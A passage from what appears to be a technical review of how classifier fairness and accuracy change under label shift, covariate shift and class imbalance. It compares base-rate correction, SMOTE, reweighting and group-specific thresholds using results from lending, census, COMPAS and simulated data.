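(change in p_A) × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = (change in p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B).

They also remark that demographic parity is preserved if both base rates change in the same proportion, but this is true only when the groups' false positive rates are equal. Suppose group A has a base rate of 50%, a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, while group B has a base rate of 25%, the same true positive rate and a false positive rate of 30%. The classifier flags 40% of each group. If both base rates fall by a fifth, to 40% and 20%, it flags 34% of A and 38% of B. To preserve parity, B's base rate would have to fall to 10%.

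The odds that a flag is right equal the base-rate odds times TPR/FPR, so a classifier with predictive parity keeps it in the new population only if the base-rate odds change by the same factor in both groups.

Asiaee and Aryan checked the formulas on simulated data with two groups, whose base rates were 30% and 50% in training. They varied the base rates between 10% and 70% after training. The gap in equalized odds, the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, stayed near 3 percentage points. The gap in demographic parity ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 points, close to what the formula predicted. Because the simulation kept the features within each class and group fixed, it confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often real populations behave this way.

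Under other kinds of shift, equalized odds can fail too. Suppose two groups start with the values in the table's "Before" column, and only one undergoes the covariate shift. Its true positive rate falls to 67% while the other group's stays at 80%.

### An old threshold at a new base rate

A classifier can stop working well even if its error rates stay the same. In the normal-score example from the previous section, the threshold that maximised accuracy was 1.67 at a base rate of 20% and 0.75 at 50%. The next table shows what happens when label shift moves the population from one base rate to the other and the threshold stays the same.

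| Threshold set for | Used at | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Errors per 1,000 | Errors per 1,000 after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 4.7% | 70% | 151 | 151 |
| 20% | 50% | 43% | 4.7% | 90% | 308 | 227 |
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 23% | 77% | 227 | 227 |
| 50% | 20% | 77% | 23% | 46% | 227 | 151 |

A classifier whose threshold was set at a 20% base rate misses 57% of positives, or 114 of every 1,000 people. In a population where half the people are positive, it still misses 57% of positives, now 285 of every 1,000 people. Its total error rate rises from 15% to 31%.

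In the other direction, the total error stays at 23%, so an auditor who tracks only accuracy would not notice a change. But positive predictive value falls from 77% to 46%, so more than half of the people flagged are now false positives.

Label shift can also hold within each group and fail in the population as a whole. Take two groups of equal size, with true positive rates of 80% and 50%. At first their base rates are 40% and 10%, so 80% of all positives come from the first group and the pooled true positive rate is 74%. If the base rates swap, only 20% of positives come from the first group and the pooled rate drops to 56%, even though each group's error rates and the overall base rate of 25% stay the same. The mix of features among the positives has changed, because more of them now come from the group whose positives are harder to detect. An auditor with only pooled figures could wrongly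 conclude that the classifier had deteriorated.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Under label shift, a developer can adapt a classifier by changing only its threshold, without retraining it or waiting for new outcomes. This works because the likelihood ratio does not depend on the base rate, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) explains.

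**Estimate the new base rate.** The developer has features for the new population but no outcomes. The simplest approach is to count flags and solve the flagged-share formula for the base rate:

p = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the threshold of 1.67, the rule flags 12.4% of a population with a 20% base rate. If it flags 23.9% of a new population, and its true and false positive rates are still 43.1% and 4.7%, the new base rate is (23.9 − 4.7) / (43.1 − 4.7), or 50%. Black box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton and colleagues introduced in 2018, generalises this to any number of classes by inverting the classifier's *confusion matrix*, the table of predicted against actual classes.

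The expectation-maximisation (EM) method, which Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002, estimates the new base rate from the scores themselves. It starts with the old base rate as a guess, adjusts everyone's risk to fit that guess, and takes the average adjusted risk as the next guess. In the label-shift column of the first table, the successive guesses are 46%, 44%, 43% and 42%, converging on the true 40%.

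Both methods depend on the label-shift assumption and can be badly wrong when it fails. In the covariate-shift column of the first table, 33% of people have the high score, so the formula gives a base rate of 22% when the true one is 40%. In the last column the scores have not changed, so the formula still gives 50%, even though the base rate has fallen. No method that uses only features could detect that fall.

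Even when label shift holds, a weak classifier makes the estimate unstable, because the formula divides any error in the flagged share by TPR − FPR. In the normal-score example, a sampling error of 1 percentage point becomes 2.6 points. EM uses more information from the scores but needs them to be well calibrated. Asiaee and Aryan therefore recommend EM for calibrated models and BBSE when the developer doubts the model. They found that the two methods performed almost identically in their experiments, and they suggest about 500 people per group are enough.

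**Shift the log-odds.** The developer then adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[p′/(1 − p′)] − ln[p/(1 − p)]

where p is the old base rate and p′ the new one. Going from 20% to 50% adds ln 4, which turns a 20% risk into 50% and a 50% risk into 80%. Under group-wise label shift, each group needs its own adjustment. The result is only as good as the original calibration, and errors matter most for risks near 0 or 1, where a small mistake in the probability is a large mistake in the odds.

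If the relative weight of false positives and false negatives has not changed, the threshold on the corrected risk stays the same, but the matching threshold on the original score changes. In this case, resetting it from 1.67 to 0.75 reduces the total error from 31% to 23%.

Correcting risk estimates for a new base rate can undo the equal error rates that equalized odds guarantees. Suppose groups A and B have the same normal score distributions and the same 20% base rate, and label shift then raises B's base rate to 50%. If the developer leaves the threshold alone, the error rates stay equal, but the classifier misclassifies 31% of B. Correcting B's risk estimates raises its true positive rate to 77% and its false positive rate to 23%, while A's remain at 43% and 4.7%. The developer therefore has to choose between equal error rates and up-to-date risk estimates. Correcting each group separately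 also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

Asiaee and Aryan combined the three steps into a procedure that restores demographic parity. In a simulation where two groups' base rates of 30% and 50% swapped, it reduced the gap between the shares flagged in each group from 10.6 percentage points to 2.0. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.0%, and the gap in equalized odds grew from about 3 points to 15. Choosing group thresholds on the uncorrected scores did nearly as well, leaving a gap of 2.3 points in the shares flagged. This makes sense because a developer can count how many people a rule flags without knowing the base rate. Estimating the base rate matters more for finding the thresholds that cause the fewest errors.

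They also tested the procedure on Adult, a dataset of about 48,000 people in which the positive class is high income and the groups are women and men. They resampled it to create new base rates.

| Base rates after the shift | Gap in flagged shares, uncorrected | Gap, corrected | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 14.9 points | 0.4 points | 85.5% | 85.0% |
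| 15% and 40% | 18.9 points | 1.3 points | 84.6% | 82.1% |

When the base rates were set further apart, at 8% and 45%, the uncorrected gap reached 21.6 points. The procedure cut it to 0.6 points, with an accuracy of 80.6%. Demographic parity reduced accuracy less when the groups' base rates were closer together.

Alsulaimawi built a system that updates its estimate of the base rate after every case. On mammography data in which positives were a quarter as common as in training, it scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines the true positive rate with positive predictive value. BBSE scored 0.61 and an uncorrected network 0.28. When Alsulaimawi added noise to the features within each class, which violates the label shift assumption, the system's F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.61 under moderate noise and below 0.35 under heavy noise. The system did worse than BBSE once calibration was so poor that predicted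 and observed risks differed by about 20 percentage points on average. It also lagged when the base rate changed too fast. Alsulaimawi acknowledges that the main tests changed base rates by resampling, so the features within each class stayed the same.

### How far fairness can move

A developer who doesn't know how the population will change cannot correct for it in advance. Results from US census data suggest that the size of the change depends heavily on whether the classifier moves to a new place or a new year. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they trained on one state and tested on the other 49, accuracy varied widely, and so did the racial gap in the share of people predicted to earn more than that amount. A classifier adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in the state it was trained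 on could violate it elsewhere.

Time made less difference than place, though Ding and colleagues did not settle why. Classifiers trained on national data from 2014 lost a little accuracy by 2018, but the gap in flagged shares stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness adjustment. They also found that adjusting each state separately achieved demographic parity nationwide with an accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 79.2% for a single national adjustment.

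A newer, larger dataset did not remove the disparities either. In 1994 data on about 50,000 people, the true positive rate for identifying high earners was 11.5 percentage points higher for White people than for Black people. In 2018 data on 1.6 million people, the gap was 14.8 points. The comparison is imperfect because $50,000, the threshold for high earners, was a much higher income in 1994.

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, worked out how bad a fairness violation could become if the shift stays within a set limit. For label shift and two groups, the new gap in flagged shares is at most

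old gap + b_A × |TPR_A − FPR_A| + b_B × |TPR_B − FPR_B|,

where b_A and b_B are the largest possible changes in the groups' base rates. If neither base rate moves by more than 5 points, and the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 60 points in both groups, the gap can grow by at most 6 points. The bound assumes that the two changes push the gap in the same direction. If both base rates rise by 5 points, the gap doesn't change at all. A more informative classifier also has a looser bound, since its flags respond more strongly to a change in the base rate.

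For covariate shift, the gap can grow by at most the sum over the two groups of

√[β(1 − β) × Var(ω)],

where β is the share of the group that the rule flagged before the shift, and ω is how much more common each set of features has become in the group. The bound is loosest when the rule flags half of a group. In the covariate-shift column of the first table, it allows a group's flagged share to change by 16.7 points, which is exactly how far it falls.

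Chen and colleagues compared these bounds with actual changes in the same census data, this time with sex as the group. They used the covariate-shift bound for moves between states, where features differed much more than incomes, and the label-shift bound for moves between years, where incomes changed more than features. The label-shift bound overestimated the real change but had the right order of magnitude. The covariate-shift bound on demographic parity was useful only for some thresholds. Neither assumption held exactly, and measuring how far each variable moved does not show that the features within each class stayed the same.

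Later work has tried to cover shifts of any type. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) searches for the worst fairness violation among all populations within a small distance of the sample. In one test, the researchers drew 1,000 cases from a set of home-equity credit data, trained a classifier and computed this worst case, then repeated the process 10,000 times. The worst case usually exceeded the true violation in the full data, as intended. But users still have to choose the distance, and they can't tell from unlabelled data whether a future shift, such as one caused by a recession, will fall within it.

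### Why matching the features can backfire

Another family of methods, called *domain adaptation*, trains a neural network to represent the features so that their distribution is similar in the old and new populations. A classifier trained on the old population should then work on the new one. This can help when the two populations have the same base rates, but it can do harm when the base rates differ.

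Suppose half of the old population is positive but only 20% of the new one is. If the representations of the two populations match perfectly, any rule based on them flags the same share of both. A rule that makes no errors on the old population flags half of it, so it also flags half of the new one, and at least 30% of the new population are false positives. For any rule based on these representations, the error rates in the two populations add up to at least 30%, the difference between the base rates.

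In *Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, Tan, Peng and Saenko (2019) tested ten adaptation methods on image recognition. In four tasks with digits, they made the classes that were common in training rare in the new data, and vice versa. Without any adaptation, average accuracy across classes was 74.8%. Eight of the ten methods did worse, and the best reached only 76.0%. In one task, a method's accuracy fell from 91% to 77% as they increased the mismatch between the class proportions.

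BBSE was among the eight, at 72.1%. It corrects for class proportions but assumes that each class looks the same in both datasets, and here the images came from different sources. The researchers' own method, which matches features class by class and estimates the new class proportions, reached 84.3%. On another dataset, where the class proportions differed naturally and less severely, most methods beat the 62.5% baseline without adaptation, but BBSE scored 55.3%.

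Digits differ greatly from loan applications, but the same base-rate arithmetic applies to both. The experiments also suggest that correcting for one kind of shift can be worse than doing nothing when another kind is present. Alsulaimawi's later tests with noisy features also suggest this.

### Tests on lending and recidivism records

Most experiments on fairness under shift create the shift artificially. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) changes the groups' shares of the Adult and COMPAS data by subsampling, and *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) does so by reweighting. Both leave the relationship between features and outcomes within each group unchanged. In the first paper's Adult test, women made up 30% of the training data and half of the test data, and correcting for this raised accuracy only from 82.9% to 83.1%, though real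 shifts may be more severe.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained three types of model on 134,804 loans that the US lending platform LendingClub made in 2013, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016 (*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, 2026). The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers by risk about as well as before, and models trained on 2016 loans did only slightly better. But the predicted risks no longer matched the default rate. Adding the same constant to every borrower's predicted log-odds of default removed most of the mismatch.

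This is what label shift predicts. If label shift were the whole explanation, every borrower's odds of default would have risen by a factor of 1.64, turning a 20% risk into 29%. But a worse economy that raised everyone's odds by a similar factor could produce much the same result, and Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that their data cannot identify the cause. The cause matters because they set the constant using the actual 2016 default rate, which a lender would not have known when it made the loans. Under label shift, the lender could have estimated that rate from the applicants' features, but not if only the risk for given features had changed, because the features themselves would have stayed the same. The audit may also have missed smaller changes in the relationship between features and default, since it detected only the larger changes when the researchers deliberately altered outcomes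 to test it.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a sequence of checks for lenders whose models have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the true and false positive rates at any threshold. The framework tests whether a change in the portfolio's composition explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and treats any remaining decline as a change in risk among borrowers with the same features. Label shift alone cannot lower the KS statistic, because it leaves both error rates unchanged at every threshold. A falling KS therefore suggests that correcting the base rate won't be enough.

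One large reported shift in recidivism data is probably an artefact. Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, compared COMPAS records from 2013 and 2014 and found that the share of defendants who reoffended rose from 33% to 64% among White defendants and from 49% to 71% among Black defendants. But Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in the widely used two-year file built by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica needed people it could observe for two years, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 belonged in the file. It removed the non-recidivists screened after that date but kept 998 recidivists. This error would produce an apparent jump in reoffending in 2014.

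Removing those 998 people lowers the two-year recidivism rate in the file from 45.1% to 36.2%. The recidivism rates that Chouldechova reported are probably also too high, because they come from ProPublica's data. ProPublica's mistake in effect created a label shift, so correcting it changes the predictive values considerably but barely affects the false negative rate. The false positive rate doesn't change at all, because the correction removes no non-recidivists.

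The file is therefore a reasonable test of base-rate estimation, though not of whether reoffending changed. Biswas and Mukherjee estimated the 2014 rates from features alone and got 59% for White defendants and 64% for Black defendants, fairly close to the recorded 64% and 71%. They had less success with a small real change in a US survey of medical care. The share of non-White respondents with at least ten medical visits fell from 12.4% in 2015 to 11.7% in 2016, and the estimate was 12.3%. Among White respondents the share stayed at 25.3%, but the estimate was 27.3%, so a correction based on it would have adjusted for a change that hadn't happened.

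## Controlled experiments on causing and correcting imbalance

Two courts or two lenders usually differ in base rates, group sizes and features, so comparing them seldom shows which difference caused which errors. In an experiment, a researcher can remove cases from a dataset until one class or group is rare, retrain the classifier and count the errors again.

### Making one class rare

Brzezinski and colleagues varied the class imbalance in Adult, an income dataset in which the positive class is high income. They drew subsets of 1,100 people in which high earners made up from 1% to 99%. Each subset had equal numbers of men and women, with the same proportion of high earners in both groups. They trained six common types of classifier on two-thirds of each subset and tested them on the rest, with 50 random splits.

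One of their scores was the G-mean, the square root of the share of correct decisions among positives times the share among negatives. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.83 when the classes were equal in size, 0.54 when 10% of people were high earners and 0.05 when 1% were. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate the log-odds, fell from 0.75 to 0.43 and then 0.06. The classifiers kept their default settings, including a threshold of 50%, so much of this fall is expected in theory. Lack of data probably explains some of it too, because the 1% subset has only 11 high earners, about seven of them in the training set.

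Making one group rare had much less effect. When women made up 1% of a subset with balanced classes, the random forest still scored 0.79. But with so few women, that score mostly measures how well the forest classifies men.

### When the measure moves instead of the errors

The gaps between men and women are harder to interpret. When 1% of people are high earners, the test set contains only about four of them, two of each sex. If a classifier has a 50% chance of identifying any high earner, man or woman, the measured gap in true positive rates will still average about 38 percentage points. With balanced classes, the test set contains about 90 high earners of each sex, and the average gap for the same classifier is 6 points.

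To study this effect without relying on any particular classifier, Brzezinski and colleagues listed all of the roughly 553 million possible tables of results for 56 people in two classes and two groups. They computed six fairness measures for each table and treated all the tables as equally likely. If each group has only one positive, the gap in true positive rates can only be 0 or 100 points, and half the outcomes give 0. A group with no positives has no true positive rate. Gaps in positive predictive value were even less stable. Gaps in accuracy and in the share of people flagged changed least, and Brzezinski and colleagues consider these two measures the most reliable for imbalanced data.

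That advice has a drawback. The two measures are stable partly because the rare class barely affects them. Suppose 1% of each group is positive, and a rule catches every positive in one group and none in the other. If the false positive rates are equal, the groups' accuracies and flagged shares each differ by only one percentage point. An auditor who cares about the positives would do better to keep using the gap in true positive rates, report its margin of error, and find more positives to test on.

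A gap can also shrink because the classifier has become worse for everyone. Ma and colleagues simulated two groups and trained classifiers on 3,000 cases from each. Half of group A's training cases were positive, while the number of positives in group B was reduced from 1,500 to 30. They tested each classifier on 5,000 people from each combination of group and class, so chance in the test set typically changes a gap by a percentage point or less. With logistic regression and a 50% threshold, the gap in true positive rates first grew, then narrowed at the most extreme imbalance because the classifier was now missing positives in both groups. The gap would be zero if a classifier flagged nobody, so it is hard to interpret without both groups' rates.

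In a second simulation, half of each group was positive and the training set always had 6,000 people, but group B shrank from 3,000 to 60. The gap between the groups generally grew while overall performance stayed fairly stable, so a developer watching only the overall figures would have missed the change.

### How the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. Another is to use *class weights*, which make an error on a positive count w times as much during training. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the weights multiply everyone's estimated odds by w, so a person whose real risk is r gets a score of

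wr / (wr + 1 − r).

This is above 50% exactly when r is above 1/(1 + w), so keeping the original model and lowering its threshold to 1/(1 + w) flags the same people. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) explains that both methods rank people by the same likelihood ratio and only change the cut-off. Changing the threshold is also more convenient. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out that building the costs of errors into training means retraining the model whenever those costs change.

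*Random oversampling* copies positives and *random undersampling* discards negatives. Both multiply the odds of a positive in the training data, much as class weights do. SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new positives. It picks a real positive, finds a few other positives with similar features, chooses one of them at random and places a new case somewhere on the line between the two.

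Developers often balance the classes exactly, which amounts to a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Equations in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) imply that exact balance is right only if the harm of a false negative relative to a false positive equals the ratio of negatives to positives, which is 19 to 1 at a base rate of 5%. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, balancing raises the true positive rate from 11% to 77% and the false positive rate from 0.3% to 23%. The classifier then flags about 254 of every 1,000 people, and 85% of those flags are wrong. A court that considers a false negative eight times as bad as a false positive would want far fewer flags.

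Changing the threshold and reweighting the classes can lead to different decisions when the model or data are imperfect. Lowering the threshold of a logistic regression shifts its boundary without changing the angle, while retraining with weights can change both. A fully grown decision tree splits until each final branch contains only one class, so copying or weighting positives can change where it splits but not how it labels a pure branch. Undersampling loses information. SMOTE changes the distribution of features within the positive class, so a new threshold on the original model's score generally can't reproduce the decisions of a model trained on SMOTE data.

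### Forty-five tasks, four types of model

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, compared these remedies on 45 classification tasks. The ratio of negatives to positives ranged from 1.5 to 178. He chose each threshold on validation data separate from the training and test data, and measured the gain in F1, which combines the true positive rate with positive predictive value. The baseline was the same type of model with no correction and a 50% threshold.

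Tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.059 on average. It helped in 138 of the 180 combinations of task and model and hurt in 31. SMOTE with a tuned threshold gained 0.076, but the median gain was 0.026 for both. Class weights with a tuned threshold gained 0.055 on the three types of model that accept weights. The averages hide a large difference between models:

| Model | Gain from tuning the threshold | Gain from SMOTE plus tuning | Added by SMOTE |
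|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 | −0.039 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 | −0.021 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 | +0.135 |

Adding SMOTE to a tuned threshold lowered F1 on average for three of the four methods, including gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The average across all four methods was higher with SMOTE only because F1 rose for the neural network.

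The benefit of a tuned threshold also depended on how rare the positives were. When the imbalance was milder than 1 to 5, tuning lowered F1 by 0.009. The gain peaked at 0.120 for ratios between 1 to 15 and 1 to 40, then fell to 0.045 beyond 1 to 100. Musayev suggests that with very few positives in the validation data, the chosen threshold depends largely on chance, though he did not test this directly.

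A single dataset can therefore be misleading. Across the 45 tasks, random forests gained more from threshold tuning than any other model did, but tuning did not help on a popular set of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. There, a random forest had an F1 of 0.861 with no correction, 0.859 with a tuned threshold, and 0.838 with SMOTE.

Musayev expected tuning to help most when a model's predicted risks were badly calibrated, but he found almost no correlation between calibration error and the benefit of tuning. One reason may be the choice of F1. Even for perfectly calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the scores can achieve. If that highest F1 is 0.4, for example, the model maximises F1 by flagging people above a 20% risk.

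Thirty of the 45 tasks used artificial data, and the other 15 came from three sources: handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine. None involved loans or arrests. F1 also doesn't reflect how serious each kind of error is, so the best threshold for F1 is not necessarily a good one for a court or a bank.

### What resampling does to predicted risks

Many lenders use the predicted risk itself, for example to set an interest rate, so a method that improves F1 can still do harm if it distorts the risks. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured this distortion with *expected calibration error*, the average difference between predicted and actual rates across ten bands of predicted risk, with more weight on bands that contain more people. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets, including Adult and German Credit, which covers 1,000 borrowers.

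The average error was 5.2 percentage points without correction, 5.8 with class weights, 6.1 with SMOTE, 6.4 with random oversampling and 18.6 with random undersampling. Every correction method raised F1 slightly, so a developer looking only at F1 would have seen an improvement.

The worst case was a dataset on yeast genes with 70 negatives for every positive, where undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.8 points to 39.5. Liu attributes most of this to the training set having only about 50 cases, because a forest trained on a balanced random sample of the same size had nearly the same error. But both training sets were balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. Balancing alone could produce an error this large, since multiplying the odds by 70 turns a real risk of 1.4% into 50%.

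A developer can undo that multiplication with the log-odds shift used to correct for label shift. Random undersampling changes how common each class is but leaves the features within each class the same, as the formula assumes. Liu relies on a 2015 paper by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues for evidence that the correction works after undersampling. He tested the formula himself on gradient boosting with SMOTE, where it increased average calibration error from 9.0 to 9.6 points. On Adult, the error rose from 3.5 to 8.2 points.

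Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE changes the features of the positive class, which the formula cannot reverse. His results for Adult suggest a more specific explanation. SMOTE roughly tripled the odds of a positive in the training data, yet the two models' average calibration error rose only from 2.2 points to 2.4, compared with 12.3 after undersampling. The trees may have learned to tell synthetic cases from real ones, perhaps because interpolating between yes-or-no features produces fractions that no real person has. Predictions for real people would then barely change, so the formula would correct for a shift that had not happened.

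Recalibration uses held-out cases with known outcomes to learn how scores correspond to actual rates. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve, and *isotonic regression* fits a rising series of steps. After SMOTE, they reduced calibration error from 6.1 points to 2.1 and 2.5. Liu calls the loss of ranking ability negligible because the AUC after Platt scaling was 0.848, close to the 0.850 of an uncorrected model. But SMOTE had raised the AUC to 0.867, and recalibrating erased that gain. Part of the loss came from setting aside 30% of the training data. Liu's main comparison also lacks a recalibrated model without SMOTE, so it can't show whether using SMOTE and then recalibrating is better than recalibrating the original model.

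### Balanced classes, unequal groups

Balancing the classes doesn't reliably make error rates more equal between groups. Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, compared ordinary SMOTE with a version that adds synthetic cases separately for men and women until the two classes are equally common within each sex. The next table shows the average gap between the sexes in true and false positive rates for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can.

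| Dataset | Larger class to smaller | No correction | SMOTE by class | SMOTE by sex and class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2.3 to 1 | 10.5 points | 5.3 points | 3.1 points |
| COMPAS | 1.2 to 1 | 20.2 points | 21.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Adult | 3.2 to 1 | 18.9 points | 30.9 points | 4.2 points |

Ordinary SMOTE halved the gap on German Credit, barely changed it on COMPAS and made it much larger on Adult. Logistic regression showed the same pattern, though with a smaller improvement on German Credit. That improvement may be partly due to chance, because the dataset contains only 109 women with bad credit.

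The class counts help explain the other two results. Ordinary SMOTE multiplies the odds of a positive by about the same factor for each sex, so it does not remove the difference in base rates. In Adult, 30% of men and 11% of women are high earners. Balancing the classes raises these shares to about 58% and 28% in the training data, which widens the difference from 19 points to 30. Many more men than women then score above the threshold. The gap in error rates between men and women grew from 7 points to 29 among low earners but hardly changed among high earners. In COMPAS, the classes are nearly equal, so SMOTE adds few cases and has little effect.

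Balancing the classes within each sex gives men and women the same base rate in training. Compared with ordinary SMOTE, it lowered balanced accuracy by less than one point on German Credit and COMPAS. On Adult, it lowered it by 1.1 points with the support vector machine and 2.4 with logistic regression. But the real base rates still differ, so the resulting scores no longer match each person's actual risk.

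Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, found a similar effect in classifiers that learn from one case at a time. In the Adult dataset, the share of high earners is 19 points higher among men than among women. When SMOTE balanced the data by class alone, the classifier's rate of high-income predictions was 31 points higher for men. Balancing by sex and class reduced this gap to 20 points and the gap in true positive rates from 12 points to 3, but the share of high earners identified fell from 80% to 74%. On a larger census dataset, the new method reduced the gaps and identified more high earners. The method also discarded cases whose predicted class changed when the recorded sex was switched, so balancing may not explain all of the improvement.

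The gap between two groups' error rates can narrow because the better-off group does worse. Ionescu and Hernandez (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets in which 7% to 14% of people were positive. Reweighting brought the groups' false negative rates closer together, partly because the classifier missed more positives in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, its false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for roughly three-quarters of the reduction in the gap.

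Whether that counts as harm depends on how the tool is used. In medicine, it could mean that more sick people go untreated. In a court, fewer flags could mean fewer people wrongly jailed, but also more offences by people the tool missed.

### Letting the data choose where to add cases

Ma and colleagues propose Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA), which searches for a better mix of groups and classes, since equal numbers in each are not necessarily best. It starts with the original data and tries adding different numbers of synthetic cases to each of the four combinations of group and class. It trains a classifier on each option and tests it on real cases left out of training. It then picks the option with the smallest gap in true positive rates among those that keep accuracy within a set limit, and repeats the process from there. When no single change helps enough,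 it searches nearby combinations before stopping.

They tested ACASA on simulated data with 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group B. The accuracy limit was a loss of one percentage point. These are averages over 200 runs with logistic regression:

| Training data | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 points | 61.9% | 0.771 |
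| All four cells balanced, by weights | 23.6 points | 73.5% | 0.792 |
| All four cells balanced, by SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% | 0.813 |
| ACASA with weights | 16.7 points | 73.1% | 0.806 |
| ACASA with SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% | 0.821 |

ACASA with SMOTE removed roughly half of the original gap, far more than exact balancing did. Accuracy also rose, but methods that led the classifier to flag more people had an advantage on this test, because half of the test cases were positive, compared with a third of the training cases. The uncorrected classifier might be more accurate on a population like the training data.

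Ma and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS data, with men and women as the groups. They trained logistic regression on age, criminal record and whether the charge was a felony, rather than using the commercial COMPAS score. Exact balancing reduced the gap, and ACASA reduced it further, mostly in its first step. They then chose a separate threshold for each sex to keep the gap below a set limit. Exact balancing then sometimes gave worse predictions than the original data, while ACASA gave better ones.

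### A separate threshold for each group

Group-specific thresholds change only the decision, not the training data. They can equalize one error rate, but usually not both. Suppose negatives in two groups have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and variance 1. Positives have a mean of 1.5 in group A and 1.0 in group B, with the same variance. A common threshold of 0.75 gives both groups a false positive rate of 23%, but it catches 77% of A's positives and only 60% of B's. Lowering B's threshold to 0.25 raises its true positive rate to 77%, but also raises its false positive rate to 40%, so the groups now have unequal error rates among people who would not reoffend or default, rather than among those who would.

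*Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (Gittlin, 2025) compared group-specific thresholds, set to maximise balanced accuracy, with synthetic data across seven types of model. It used the Adult dataset, with groups defined by race, and data on 30,000 credit-card clients, 22% of whom defaulted, with groups defined by sex. The synthetic cases came from SMOTE and from CT-GAN, a neural network that learns to generate rows of a table.

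On the card data, logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 60.3% without correction, 61.9% with CT-GAN, 65.0% with SMOTE and 68.7% with group-specific thresholds on the original data. Gradient boosting had 65.7% without correction, 67.4% with SMOTE and 70.9% with the thresholds. Combining SMOTE with the thresholds gave a lower balanced accuracy than the thresholds alone, at 66.3% for logistic regression and 67.6% for gradient boosting.

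Gittlin concludes that group-specific thresholds work better than synthetic data, but his experiment does not show that the thresholds need to differ by group. He compared them with models using a 50% threshold, not with a single tuned threshold for everyone. With calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy is the base rate, here 22%, so lowering the threshold from 50% for everyone should bring a large gain. In the logistic regression before any correction, the sex with the lower balanced accuracy was only about one point below the overall figure. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from lowering the threshold for both sexes.

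The results for the worst-off group in Adult were also mixed. With gradient boosting, that group's balanced accuracy was 72.5% without correction, 75.3% with group-specific thresholds and 77.4% with SMOTE alone. For one weak linear model, the thresholds left a racial group at 50.0%, no better than guessing. Small groups provide few cases for choosing a threshold, which may partly explain the mixed results. Using a person's race or sex in the decision also raises legal problems, especially in lending.

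### Gaps that more data can close

None of these methods adds information about real people. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offered a way to work out whether a gap calls for more data, a different model or new variables. They split each group's error into three parts, which *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) also describes. *Noise* is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. *Bias* is the error a model makes because it cannot represent that rule, however much data it has. *Variance* is the additional error that comes from training on one limited sample and not another. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

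|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|,

where N, B and V are each group's noise, bias and variance.

Suppose a model is wrong about 15% of people in one group and 24% in another. Of the 9-point gap, 5 points come from variance, 1 from bias and 3 from noise. Collecting more cases from the second group could close up to 5 points, and a more flexible model could close 1. The last 3 would remain until someone recorded new features that better predict the outcome in that group, such as job security for borrowers with short credit histories.

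Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can remove the gap in their error rates on average without new information or extra bias or variance. A developer limited to the existing features can therefore equalize these errors only by making predictions worse than necessary for at least one group.

The three differences can also have opposite signs. If one group has more noise and the other has more variance, the two differences partly cancel, and collecting more data can make the gap larger. A developer can check how the gap changes by training on a quarter, a half and then all of the existing data. If the gap is still shrinking at the full size, that suggests more data would help, but if it has levelled off, the cause is more likely to be the model or the features. SMOTE may reduce variance by filling in sparse regions, but it cannot reduce noise, because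 every synthetic case uses the same features as the real ones.

### What benchmark experiments leave out

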